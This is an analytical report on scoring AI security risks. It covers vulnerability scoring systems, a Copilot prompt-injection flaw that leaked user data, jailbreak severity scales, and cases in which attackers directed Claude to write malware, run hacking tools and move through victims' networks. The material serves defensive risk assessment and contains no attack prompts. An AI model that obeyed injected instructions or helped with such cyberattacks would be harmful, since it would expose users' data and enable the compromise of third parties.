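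Multiplying the number of attempts, the success rate and the loss gives the correct expected loss if the success rate is measured among the attacks people actually make and the loss is averaged over the attacks that succeed. The estimate goes wrong when a team takes the success rate from a laboratory test, guesses the number of attempts separately, and leaves both unchanged after adding a defence. The team should instead recalculate all three factors for each defence it is considering, and include the routes attackers would switch to.

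### What real attackers do

Estimating the number of attempts requires evidence about attackers. The "toy games" that Gilmer and colleagues criticised in 2018 do not provide it. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign, which is easier than computing a pattern of stickers. Apruzzese and colleagues put a similar criticism in the title of a 2022 paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

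Spring and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to threat models. In most research, these are assumptions that make the mathematics manageable, whereas security teams base theirs on what attackers have done or could do. Someone with permission to alter a file can usually change all of it, so a limit of 8/255 per pixel is implausible for that attacker. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that machine-learning exploits tend to be developed without accounting for the difficulty of gaining access, changes in lighting, noisy data transmission and backup sensors.

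Evidence about people who misuse language models is now much better. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. About two thirds used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 used it to spread from one computer to others inside a victim's network (lateral movement). The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

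The most dangerous operation was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. It compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The attackers built software that let Claude run hacking tools, break into a web server, collect passwords and keys, and use them to move through the victim's systems. People set the overall direction and controlled the final download of stolen data. The campaign used 30 known hacking techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts did, so counting techniques would not have identified it as the most dangerous. Guru and colleagues also found that an attacker's technical skill only weakly predicted the other parts of the risk score.

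More recent cases support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm. They include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations and exploit development by a group of Chinese undergraduates, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. If small groups can now do work that used to require a state's resources, defenders can't assume that a difficult attack is unlikely.

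These cases are strong evidence that many people want harmful help from models, but they don't show how likely any particular jailbreak is. Guru and colleagues classify what people did with Claude rather than how they got past its safeguards. Their sample covers only one company's models, and only banned accounts with enough detail to classify. Nobody can calculate a success rate from these figures without the number of attempts and the share that failed.

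### Research attacks that need full access

If a developer keeps a model's parameters secret and an easier attack works, an attack that requires the parameters is weak evidence of what most attackers will do now. A team that has to choose should usually fix the vulnerability to the easier attack first. For an open-weight model, though, requiring the parameters barely reduces how likely an attack is to be used.

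Secrecy can also fail. Spring and colleagues cite work in which attackers with only query access reconstructed certain networks almost exactly from the networks' outputs. An attack may also take far more resources to discover than to use. A program found the ring trick against KataGo, but a human expert could then use it unaided. Analysts assessing a full-access attack should therefore estimate the resources needed to find it separately from those needed to repeat it. If the finished attack also works on models whose parameters are secret, one skilled team can supply it to others.

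## Scoring systems for AI vulnerabilities

Security teams widely use three systems to rank software flaws. CVSS rates a flaw's severity, EPSS predicts whether anyone will try to exploit it, and SSVC helps teams decide what to do about it. The systems designed for AI either build on these three or are meant to supply what they lack.

### CVSS, EPSS and SSVC

CVSS, which Spring and colleagues tried on gradient descent, scores a flaw from 0 to 10. An analyst records whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how complex the attack is, and whether it requires a login or an action by a user. The analyst then rates the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. These answers produce the base score. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, specifies in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) that the base answers represent qualities that stay constant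 over time and across environments. Separate Threat and Environmental answers adjust the score for what attackers are doing and for how one organization uses the software.

The CVSS base score measures severity rather than risk, and FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) advises against using it alone. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* treats the base score as a worst case, which an organization can turn into an estimate of its own risk by scoring the other metrics too.

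Weaknesses in models don't fit the base questions well. Suppose a jailbreak works once in 1,000 attempts. An analyst could rate its complexity as high, because nearly every attempt fails, or as low, because a short script can make 1,000 attempts. As with gradient descent, the harm depends on the use, so no single answer holds in every environment. The answers also change over time if the developer keeps adjusting the filters. In version 3.1, which many published scores still use, the analyst can also record whether an official fix exists, but a filter that stops 95% of attempts has no obvious entry.

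The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine-learning model, built on records of observed attacks, that estimates the probability that someone will attempt to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. An attempt against any system counts, according to CMS's *Assessing Vulnerability Risks*, a US government guide. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes a version to which more than 170 experts contributed, and which was 82% better than its predecessors at identifying the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. Each entry in the CVE catalogue gets a new score every day, but users have to assess the rest of the risk by other means, according to FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

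A jailbreak usually has no CVE entry, so it gets no EPSS score. Adding an entry for a weakness that all language models share would not help much. Somebody attempts a prompt injection somewhere every day, so the probability for prompt injection in general would be close to 1 every month, whichever product a team wanted to protect. EPSS also predicts attempts rather than successes, and when an attack works only some of the time, attempts can outnumber successes by a factor of thousands.

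Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. In the version used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, an analyst answers four questions:

1. Is anyone exploiting the flaw?
2. Can an attacker automate the attack?
3. Does a successful attack give partial or total control?
4. How much do the organization's mission and the public's well-being depend on the affected system?

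Each combination of answers leads to an action, from monitoring the flaw to dealing with it immediately. Different organizations can use different trees, since a supplier decides whether to write a patch and a customer decides when to install it.

Some of these questions are ambiguous for a model too. Attackers are exploiting prompt injection in general, but perhaps not the particular injection in a report. An attacker may have total control over one reply and none over the next. The actions mostly concern how soon to apply a fix, which doesn't help when no fix exists. However, a team can rewrite a decision tree much more easily than a formula, and could add actions such as removing an agent's access to email or requiring a person to approve payments.

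### Microsoft's severity classification

Microsoft uses a separate classification to triage reports about its AI systems. It has three categories: manipulating a model's response to an individual input, manipulating the model during training, and using the model to infer private information. These are some of the ratings:

| Weakness | Consequence or material at stake | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or evasion of a classifier | The attacker takes another user's data or acts with that user's privileges, with no action by the user | Critical |
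| Prompt injection or evasion of a classifier | The same, but the user has to click something | Important |
| Prompt injection or evasion of a classifier | The attacker only influences the output | Content issue |
| Poisoned training data | Decisions or content that affect other users | Critical |
| Poisoned training data | Decisions or content that affect only the attacker | Low |
| Copying the model through its outputs | Confidential model | Critical |
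| Reconstructing training data | Confidential data | Important |
| Extracting the system prompt | Any | Not in scope |

Microsoft assesses content issues separately, under its responsible AI principles. It also considers how easy a weakness is to exploit, but the published table has no scale for this.

Rating the consequence avoids several of the problems with CVSS. Raters don't have to assign a severity to a model that serves thousands of products. The same planted instruction can be Critical in an assistant that can send a user's files to a stranger, but only a content issue in a chatbot that has no access to anything.

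The classification works less well for evasion. Microsoft's example is an attacker who alters an image so that a classifier mislabels it. The table lists the same three consequences for evasion as for prompt injection, but mislabelling an image rarely exposes another user's data. If a car's camera system misread an altered stop sign, the closest match would be the "content issue" row, although people could die. Microsoft reserves the right to classify cases that the table doesn't cover and would presumably do so here, but the rating would then come from its staff's judgement rather than the classification.

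### AIVSS

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of web security risks, publishes the most detailed public formula for scoring vulnerabilities in AI agents. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Version 0.8 dates from March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and the security vendor Spektion still listed it as the current version in mid-2026.

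Write *B* for the CVSS 4.0 base score, *F* for the sum of ten factors, *T* for the maturity of known exploits and *M* for the strength of existing defences. The score is

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left[B + (10-B)\cdot\frac{F}{10}\cdot T\right] M.$$

The assessor gives each factor 0, 0.5 or 1. The factors are:

- acting without human approval
- control of outside tools
- control through natural language
- use of context from its surroundings
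- unpredictable behaviour
- decisions that are hard to trace
- memory that lasts between sessions
- the ability to take on different identities
- work with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

*T* is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if no exploit is known. *M* ranges from 1 for weak or no defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The base score is 2.1, which leaves 7.9 points below the maximum of 10. That gap is multiplied by 0.65, because the factors add up to 6.5, and by 0.97, because a demonstration exists, giving an increase of 4.98. With no defences, the final score is 7.1, which counts as High. OWASP takes such a large increase as a sign that the deployment is the main problem.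 It recommends limiting the agent's autonomy, tools and memory instead of concentrating on a patch, which is good advice because nobody knows how to patch this weakness.

The score itself is harder to defend. The assistant in this example has no relevant tools and does little harm, yet its score falls in the same band as those of flaws that CVSS rates as High. This is partly because every factor has equal weight, so understanding natural language counts as much as controlling a company's cloud servers. If an agent has all ten factors in full and no defences, and attackers are exploiting the flaw, the formula gives a score of 10 however harmless the flaw is.

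High scores also make vulnerabilities hard to rank. OWASP's ten examples have base scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their final scores run only from 7.1 to 10, with seven rated Critical and three High. Defences can't spread the scores out much, because even the strongest lower a score by only a third. OWASP set this limit because it says no defence can fully remove the risk that an agent's abilities add, but it calls the limit provisional and plans to adjust it as organizations report how well their defences work.

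### Expert comparisons and attack graphs

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) combines an expert ranking of attacks with a map of the network where the model runs. The ranking comes from the analytic hierarchy process, which turns pairwise comparisons into weights.

For example, suppose a security expert thinks an attack's impact matters twice as much as the access it requires, which in turn matters twice as much as the attack's reliability. The weights are then 4:2:1, or about 57%, 29% and 14%. An expert's answers are rarely this consistent, so the method finds the weights that fit them best. Most people find it easier to compare two things than to choose percentages for a whole list. But the weights still express opinions, and if all the experts share a wrong belief about attackers, comparing pairs won't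 correct it.

An attack graph shows how an attacker could move from one weakness to the next. MulVAL, a program that generates these graphs, represents each computer by its software, running services, file permissions and network connections. It treats a file of training data like any other file, although someone who can change that file may be able to control the decisions of every model trained on it. Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL to include the parts of a machine-learning system and the attacks on them.

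With such a graph, a bank might discover that an attacker could go from an employee's infected laptop to a shared data store, alter the training data there, and cause the next version of the bank's fraud detector to approve stolen cards. Removing the laptop's permission to write to the data store would block this route, even if the detector remained just as easy to poison. Unlike a list of scores, the graph can reveal an ordinary permission that someone can change when the weakness in the model can't be patched. However, the graph requires an accurate and current map of the network, which takes work to maintain.

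### FRAME

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, rely less on experts. The owner of a system fills in a questionnaire about how it works, what a particular attacker could do to it, and how bad each kind of failure would be. The attacker might be a customer or an employee, and each gets a separate assessment. ChatGPT rewrites the questions to suit the system, so the owner doesn't need to know about adversarial attacks. The program then scores every attack on a fixed list:

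1. **Feasibility.** It multiplies the owner's ratings, each between 0 and 1, for all the conditions that the attack requires. It takes the logarithm and rescales the results so that the most feasible attack on this system gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
2. **Success rate.** It averages the success rates that researchers have published for similar attacks on similar systems, with more weight on closer matches.
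3. **Likelihood.** It multiplies feasibility by success rate, once for digital attacks and once for physical ones such as printed stickers, then computes the probability that at least one of the two works.
4. **Impact.** It combines the severities *sᵢ* of the harms that the attack can cause.

The final score is

$$S = 10\,\bigl[1-(1-L_{\text{digital}})(1-L_{\text{physical}})\bigr]\Bigl[1-\prod_i(1-s_i)\Bigr].$$

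The paper's printed formula omits the "1 −" from the impact term, which would make the score fall as the harm grew, but its text describes the version above.

Suppose an attack that disguises spam has no physical form, a feasibility of 0.9 and a published success rate of 80%. Its likelihood is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If it can cause two harms with severities of 0.7 and 0.5, the impact is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and the score is 10 × 0.72 × 0.85 = 6.1. The program also sets some scores to zero. For example, if a system reveals only its final decision, attacks that need the model's parameters get zero, which is reasonable only as long as the parameters stay secret. The program gives the owner a ranked list of attacks, with scenarios written by ChatGPT for the top five.

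The rescaling makes the scores unsuitable for comparing systems. If a company made every attack on its system ten times less feasible, all the logarithms would fall by the same amount and the rescaled values would hardly change. The most feasible attack on a system gets 1 however well guarded the system is. FRAME can therefore help an owner decide which attack to deal with first, but not whether the system is safe enough or whether a defence has reduced the overall risk.

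The success rates are also doubtful estimates of what real attackers would achieve. They come from academic papers, 56% of them on computer vision, and researchers are more likely to publish attacks that work. ChatGPT extracted the data from the papers. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of the records by hand and found an average accuracy of 0.8, so a fair amount of the data is probably wrong.

FRAME was tested on six real applications, including an email security system and one that scores customer feedback for online shops. The systems' owners reviewed the results, as did specialists in adversarial attacks, and the paper reports strong agreement with the specialists. That suggests the many companies without such a specialist could use FRAME to get a ranking close to a specialist's. The agreement doesn't establish that the specialists' rankings are right, which would require comparing them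 with attacks that later took place.

### A prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

CVE-2025-32711, which Microsoft disclosed in June 2025, shows how far ratings of a single flaw can diverge. An attacker could inject commands into Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, and make it disclose information over a network. The attacker needed no account, and the victim didn't have to click anything.

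GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists two CVSS 3.1 base scores for it, one from Microsoft and one from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD):

| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of attack | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Loss of availability | None | None |
| Impact | 4.7 | 3.6 |
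| Base score | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) |

Both analyses agree that the attack is as easy as CVSS allows for an attack over a network. NVD's score is the sum of 3.9 and 3.6. When the scope changes, CVSS 3.1 also multiplies the sum by 1.08, so Microsoft's score is

$$1.08 \times (3.9 + 4.7) \approx 9.3.$$

Scope accounts for most of the gap. Changing it alone would raise NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6, and adding the small loss of integrity would bring the score to 9.3.

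The scope changes if a flaw in one component lets an attacker harm something that a different security authority controls. Neither organization gives reasons in its entry, but Microsoft may have treated Copilot and the user's information as separate, while NVD may have treated them as one service. Both views are defensible because such an assistant is meant to cross the boundary between itself and the user's information. NVD's other answers match the public description, which mentions only disclosure of information. Microsoft knew more about the flaw and may have counted the attacker's influence over Copilot's actions as a loss of integrity.

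CVSS 4.0 replaces scope with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems. Analysts could still disagree, but readers would see where each thought the damage occurred. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists the flaw's version 4.0 score as pending. AIVSS accepts only version 4.0 scores, so anyone applying it to the flaw would have had to produce a base score first.

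Microsoft also recorded that no exploit was known and that an official fix existed. These two entries lower the CVSS score from 9.3 to 8.1. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) shows the same calculation for a similar Copilot flaw that Microsoft disclosed four months later and rated identically.

CISA's SSVC entry for CVE-2025-32711 lists no exploitation, an attack that can be automated, and total technical impact. CISA had first rated the impact as partial but changed the rating within three days, according to the history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). GCVE lists the later flaw as not automatable, although Microsoft gave the same CVSS answers for both. The public entries don't recommend an action, because that also depends on a question about mission that each organization has to answer for itself.

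The EPSS scores also differ, at 7.2% for CVE-2025-32711 and 0.5% for the later flaw, though they come from different dates. The 7.2% score is higher than the scores of 94% of catalogued vulnerabilities. But Copilot runs only on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, so attempts to exploit it now should fail.

Under Microsoft's classification, the flaw is clearly Critical because it exposed another user's data without any action by that user. Assigning this rating requires no decision about scope, and Microsoft's engineers can use it to decide what to fix first. All of the ratings were much less useful to customers, who had nothing to install. Customers could more usefully reconsider which files and messages Copilot could read, which would also limit the damage from the next such flaw.

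### Choosing between the systems

| System | What it measures | Who supplies the judgement | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Severity of a flaw | Supplier or database analyst, then each organization | Each organization sets its own deadlines |
| EPSS | Probability of an attempted attack within 30 days | A model built on observed attacks | Each organization sets its own threshold |
| SSVC | Urgency for one organization | Analysts and the organization | An action at the end of the tree |
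| Microsoft's classification | Consequence of a flaw in its AI systems | Microsoft's security staff | Microsoft decides what to fix first |
| AIVSS | Severity, raised by an agent's abilities | An assessor, with help from the developers | Limits on the agent's autonomy, tools or memory |
| Bitton and colleagues | Severity of attacks and the routes to them | Security experts | Blocking a step on a route |
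| FRAME | Likelihood and impact of each attack on one system | The system's owner and published experiments | Defences against the top-ranked attacks |

A team that can't patch a model will benefit most from systems that identify changes to make outside the model, such as attack graphs or an SSVC tree with suitable actions. AIVSS is useful for the same reason, though its list of factors is probably more useful than its score. EPSS has the strongest supporting evidence because FIRST can compare its predictions with the attacks that follow. Building an equivalent for models would require a shared record of attacks on them, including failed ones.

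These systems suit prompt injection better than jailbreaks. If a user gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, no other user's data leaks and the service keeps running normally. An analyst could reasonably answer "none" to all three CVSS questions about harm, which gives a base score of 0. Microsoft's table would classify it as a content issue. The harm falls on people outside the system, so developers have begun building separate scales for jailbreaks.

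## Rating jailbreaks by what they add

On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, restricting foreigners' access to them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access worldwide. It announced Fable 5's return on 30 June. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the controls followed a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had allegedly found. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and write code to exploit them.

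The government considered a jailbreak a national security threat if it could turn a leading model into a tool for cyberattacks. Anthropic answered that the reported behaviour was not unusual, because in its tests several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the same demonstrations. It described the bypass as a borderline case involving routine defensive work. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, independently verified this.

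Anthropic's tests don't fully resolve the government's concern. If weaker models can find and exploit the same flaws, the demonstration gave attackers nothing new. But the same technique might work on harder tasks that only Fable 5 can do. To find out, testers would have to try it on tasks the weaker models can't do.

The dispute is likely to recur, because Anthropic thinks that probably no model can be made fully robust to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber also cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof does not show how much harm the remaining prompts allow, and in June developers and governments had no agreed scale for measuring that harm.

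### Capability gain

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale starts from capability gain, how far a successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. Those tools include vulnerability scanners, public collections of exploits, and fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails.

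A jailbreak can work every time and still add nothing to an attacker's capabilities, for example if it only gets a model to explain an attack that anyone could find with a search engine. Unreliable output also lowers the gain. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 100 supposed flaws in a program and only five are real. Only someone who is already an expert could tell which five, and anyone else would waste most of their effort on the other 95.

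Anthropic illustrates the measure with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. It assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so jailbreaking a model into finding it then would have produced a large capability gain and been rated severe. Jailbreaking a model into finding the same flaw today produces no gain and gets the lowest rating, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

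A CJS rating therefore means little without a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. By the same reasoning, if Anthropic's tests were right and the June technique could do no more than the demonstrations, its capability gain was about zero.

Anthropic puts particular weight on whether the output helps experts and not only beginners, which is debatable. A jailbreak that doubles the speed of ten experts adds the work of ten more, while one that lets 1,000 beginners each do a tenth of an expert's work adds the work of 100. The second kind of gain is realistic, since Anthropic's own misuse cases include undergraduates who developed exploits. If beginners can already get such help from other models, the comparison with existing tools would lower the score anyway.

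### The CJS scale

The scale has four axes:

| Axis | Low scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 if the attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | 4 if the output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | 0 if the technique works on only one vulnerability | The same technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
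| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | The model does most of the work, and the user needs little skill with language models |
| Discoverability | 0 if finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Full marks if the technique is public or very easy to find |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. If a jailbreak takes an experienced prompter a week to set up and then produces exploits that few security researchers could write, it scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

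The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a level from CJS-0 (None, or Informational) through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4 (Critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Adding the points is reasonable for such a scale because expected loss is a product of several factors, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. If each point meant a threefold increase in danger, two extra points would mean a ninefold increase, whichever axes they came from. This works only if a point means about the same increase on every axis, and establishing that would take data on real attacks.

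If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and the finding gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Without this rule, a famous trick that reveals only public information would earn points on the other three axes. Multiplying the axis scores would also give zero in this case.

The total is also a floor. Assessors may raise the final level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

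- One output is severe enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to fix.
- The jailbreak combines with other open findings to create a materially greater risk.

The floor stops a developer from arguing for a lower rating after the scores are totalled, but it does little to stop a lenient assessor from choosing lower scores on the axes. It also prevents assessors from lowering a rating when the scores overstate the danger. If they raise many ratings, findings may cluster at the top, as they do in AIVSS.

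### The Forum's framework

By early November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had released version 1.0 of a similar scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit, and Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four factors, each scored from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity and the others likelihood:

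| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About the same ability as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
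| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of computing, special access or specialized infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores from the two groups add up to a rating from low to critical. A jailbreak that scores 0 may still be harmful, but the developer should handle it through ordinary policies and security ratings instead.

Simply adding up the factor scores could rank jailbreaks in the wrong order. Suppose jailbreak A fully unlocks a leading model for every kind of cyberattack, but only an expert with special access can find and use it, so it scores 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 6. Jailbreak B is a public trick that lets a beginner run a slightly better version of one common attack, and it scores 1 + 0 + 3 + 3 = 7. The Forum treats capability gain as the most important factor and uses it as both a floor and a ceiling for the others, which should keep B below A.

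The Forum defines the bottom of the capability-gain scale, 0, by comparison with existing tools, but the top, 3, by comparison with an unprotected model. If a model without safeguards is only slightly better than the free alternatives, a jailbreak that removes every safeguard fits the description of a 3 even though the attacker gains little. Anthropic's draft avoids this problem by tying its top score to expert-level output.

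The Forum's likelihood score measures how easy an attack is, not how many people want to carry it out or whether anyone already has. Anthropic's draft has the same gap. Resilient Cyber points out that CISA has replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with ones based on SSVC, whose first step is to check whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. If two jailbreaks have the same four scores, one found in a criminal group's logs should be more urgent than one that only its discoverer has tried.

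The Forum advises against relying on the framework yet, according to Tom's Hardware. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026.

### 0DIN's formula

0DIN, which collects jailbreaks from outside researchers, had already published a scoring formula that does not measure capability gain. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* presents it as a way to rank jailbreak techniques, much as CVSS ranks software flaws. Write *V* for the share of tested vendors that the technique affects, *M* for the share of tested models, *R* for the share of subjects to which an attacker can redirect it, and *F* for the average fidelity of the output. The score is

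$$10\,(0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F).$$

In the example from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a technique works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity. It scores 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95.

The number of vendors and models affected makes up 40% of 0DIN's score. Anthropic's and the Forum's factors don't count vendors, although when a technique works on several companies' models, each of those companies has to fix it. But 0DIN's formula can give a high score to a technique that is of little use to an attacker. A technique that gets every model to repeat freely available instructions on every subject, with perfect fidelity, scores 10.

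The formula can also underrate a dangerous jailbreak. Suppose one model out of ten can do something that no existing tool can, and a jailbreak unlocks only that ability in only that model. With five vendors, perfect output and no way to redirect the technique, the score is

$$10\,(0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.15 \times 0.1 + 0 + 0.30) = 3.65.$$

0DIN's score is therefore a better guide to how widespread a weakness is than to how much harm it adds. A developer could use the score to decide which techniques to discuss with other companies, and use capability gain to decide which jailbreaks of its own models to deal with first.

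### When rival models set the baseline

A jailbreak's capability gain falls as other tools improve, even if the jailbreak stays the same. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice, which is a good reason to update the baseline. Blocking a request that a free tool would answer does little to stop attackers and hinders defenders.

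But a jailbreak's rating can fall even as the danger grows. If a freely available model can now write an exploit that only one company's model could write last year, a jailbreak of that company's model loses most of its capability gain, even though more people can write the exploit than before. Because the rating covers only what one jailbreak adds, a government that wants to know how much danger it faces has to look at the total capability available to attackers.

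Including other jailbroken models in the baseline creates a worse problem. Suppose the same technique unlocks the leading models of five companies. Each company could argue that its own model adds nothing, because attackers can get the same help from the other four. All five would then rate the jailbreak at zero, although together they could block it.

This can happen even when the company and the attacker both behave as usual. FAR.AI warns that an attacker refused by one model can move to the next, and it found universal jailbreaks for two leading models at under $300 each. If those models count as available tools, the weakest safeguards on the market lower the ratings of jailbreaks in everyone else's models. The Forum's approach seems vulnerable to this, since Tom's Hardware explains that the baseline includes other language models with fewer safeguards.

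Assessors could rate the shared technique once for the whole industry, comparing what attackers can do now with what they could do if every affected company blocked it. They could also separate the alternatives that nobody can withdraw, such as downloaded models and published exploits, from those that a company could still fix. A jailbreak that adds nothing only because a rival hasn't fixed its own model would then keep a high priority.

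### Developers as their own judges

Resilient Cyber objects that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility. In the June suspension, for example, Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in concluding that the jailbreak added little, and it ran the tests that supported this conclusion. The Forum's involvement only partly answers the objection, because its members include the main developers.

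Self-assessment doesn't always produce low scores. Microsoft rated its own Copilot flaw at 9.3, well above the 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database. Developers may also be the only ones able to measure how much of a model's ability a jailbreak unlocks, because that requires running the model without safeguards.

It is better for developers to supply the evidence and for somebody else to check the score. CAISI's check of Anthropic's new classifier shows that a government body can verify this kind of claim, although testing whether a filter blocks one known technique is much easier than estimating capability gain. Resilient Cyber proposes moving the scale itself to an independent standards group and considers OWASP the most natural choice. It warns that if every developer and regulator had its own scale, security teams would have to translate between them.

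Even an independent rating would leave out what a jailbroken model can access. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same technique is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. This matters less when the attacker only wants instructions or code, because the damage then happens outside the deployed system. A company that deploys an agent has to add its own assessment of what the agent can access.

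### Misuse outside cybersecurity

Anthropic's scale and the Forum's framework rate only how much a jailbreak helps with cyberattacks. 0DIN scores a wider range of subjects. *JEF Framework Expansion* describes how 0DIN went from four scoring modules to seven, including fentanyl synthesis and turning anthrax into a weapon. It added the new modules because attackers were applying the same techniques to drugs, weapons, biological threats and copyrighted material.

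If a technique gets a model to provide one cyber exploit and detailed help with a biological weapon, the breadth axis of Anthropic's cyber scales counts only the exploit. The four scores don't include the broader danger, though an assessor may still raise the level because of it.

Capability gain would be difficult to measure in biology. For cyber misuse, a tester can run a scanner, a weaker model and a jailbroken model on the same software and compare the flaws they find. There is no equally quick and safe way to test whether instructions for growing a pathogen would work, or whether they would help someone who already has a textbook. 0DIN avoids this difficulty by scoring the output itself, but accurate output can still be useless to an attacker who already has the same information. Starting with cyber misuse makes sense because the comparison is easiest to test there, as long as nobody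 reads a low cyber rating as a low overall rating.

### Reporting jailbreaks

A scale is useful only if the people who find jailbreaks can report them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that the current system for reporting them needs repair. One co-author has experience of this work, having found universal jailbreaks in leading models.

Researchers need explicit permission to test, because their requests look like a criminal's and could get them banned. They also need somewhere to send their reports. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The programme covers one model and one kind of misuse, so a researcher whose technique works on five companies' models would have to find another way to report it to the other four.

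Anthropic's discoverability axis could also discourage private reports. A technique can score 0 because a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, even if it was easy to find. Publishing it would raise that score to the maximum and might raise its CJS level. If developers fix high-rated jailbreaks first, a researcher who is tired of waiting for a fix has a reason to publish, which also helps attackers.

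The low score is reasonable while the technique stays secret, but other people can discover it independently. The Forum's version handles this better because it includes how hard the technique is to find. If a graduate student found a jailbreak in an afternoon with an ordinary account, others could probably find it too, even if the student told no one.

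## Ranking a list of findings

A security team usually has more findings than it can afford to fix, and severity scores don't tell it how to divide the money. An invented example shows how much the order of a list depends on what the team ranks by. An online marketplace has four open findings. Sellers can alter a photo so that the image filter misses a banned product (A). Strangers can plant instructions in emails that make the company's email agent leak files (B). Thieves can adjust the details of a payment until the fraud model approves a stolen card (C). A broad jailbreak gets the company's chatbot to help with serious crimes (D). The team makes these estimates:

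| Finding | Attempts a year | Success rate | Average loss per success | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: image evasion | 20 | 95% | $500 | $9,500 |
| B: prompt injection of the email agent | 5,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $2,000,000 |
| C: evasion of the fraud model | 10,000 | 30% | $150 | $450,000 |
| D: broad jailbreak | 1 serious attempt | 60% | $500,000 | $300,000 |

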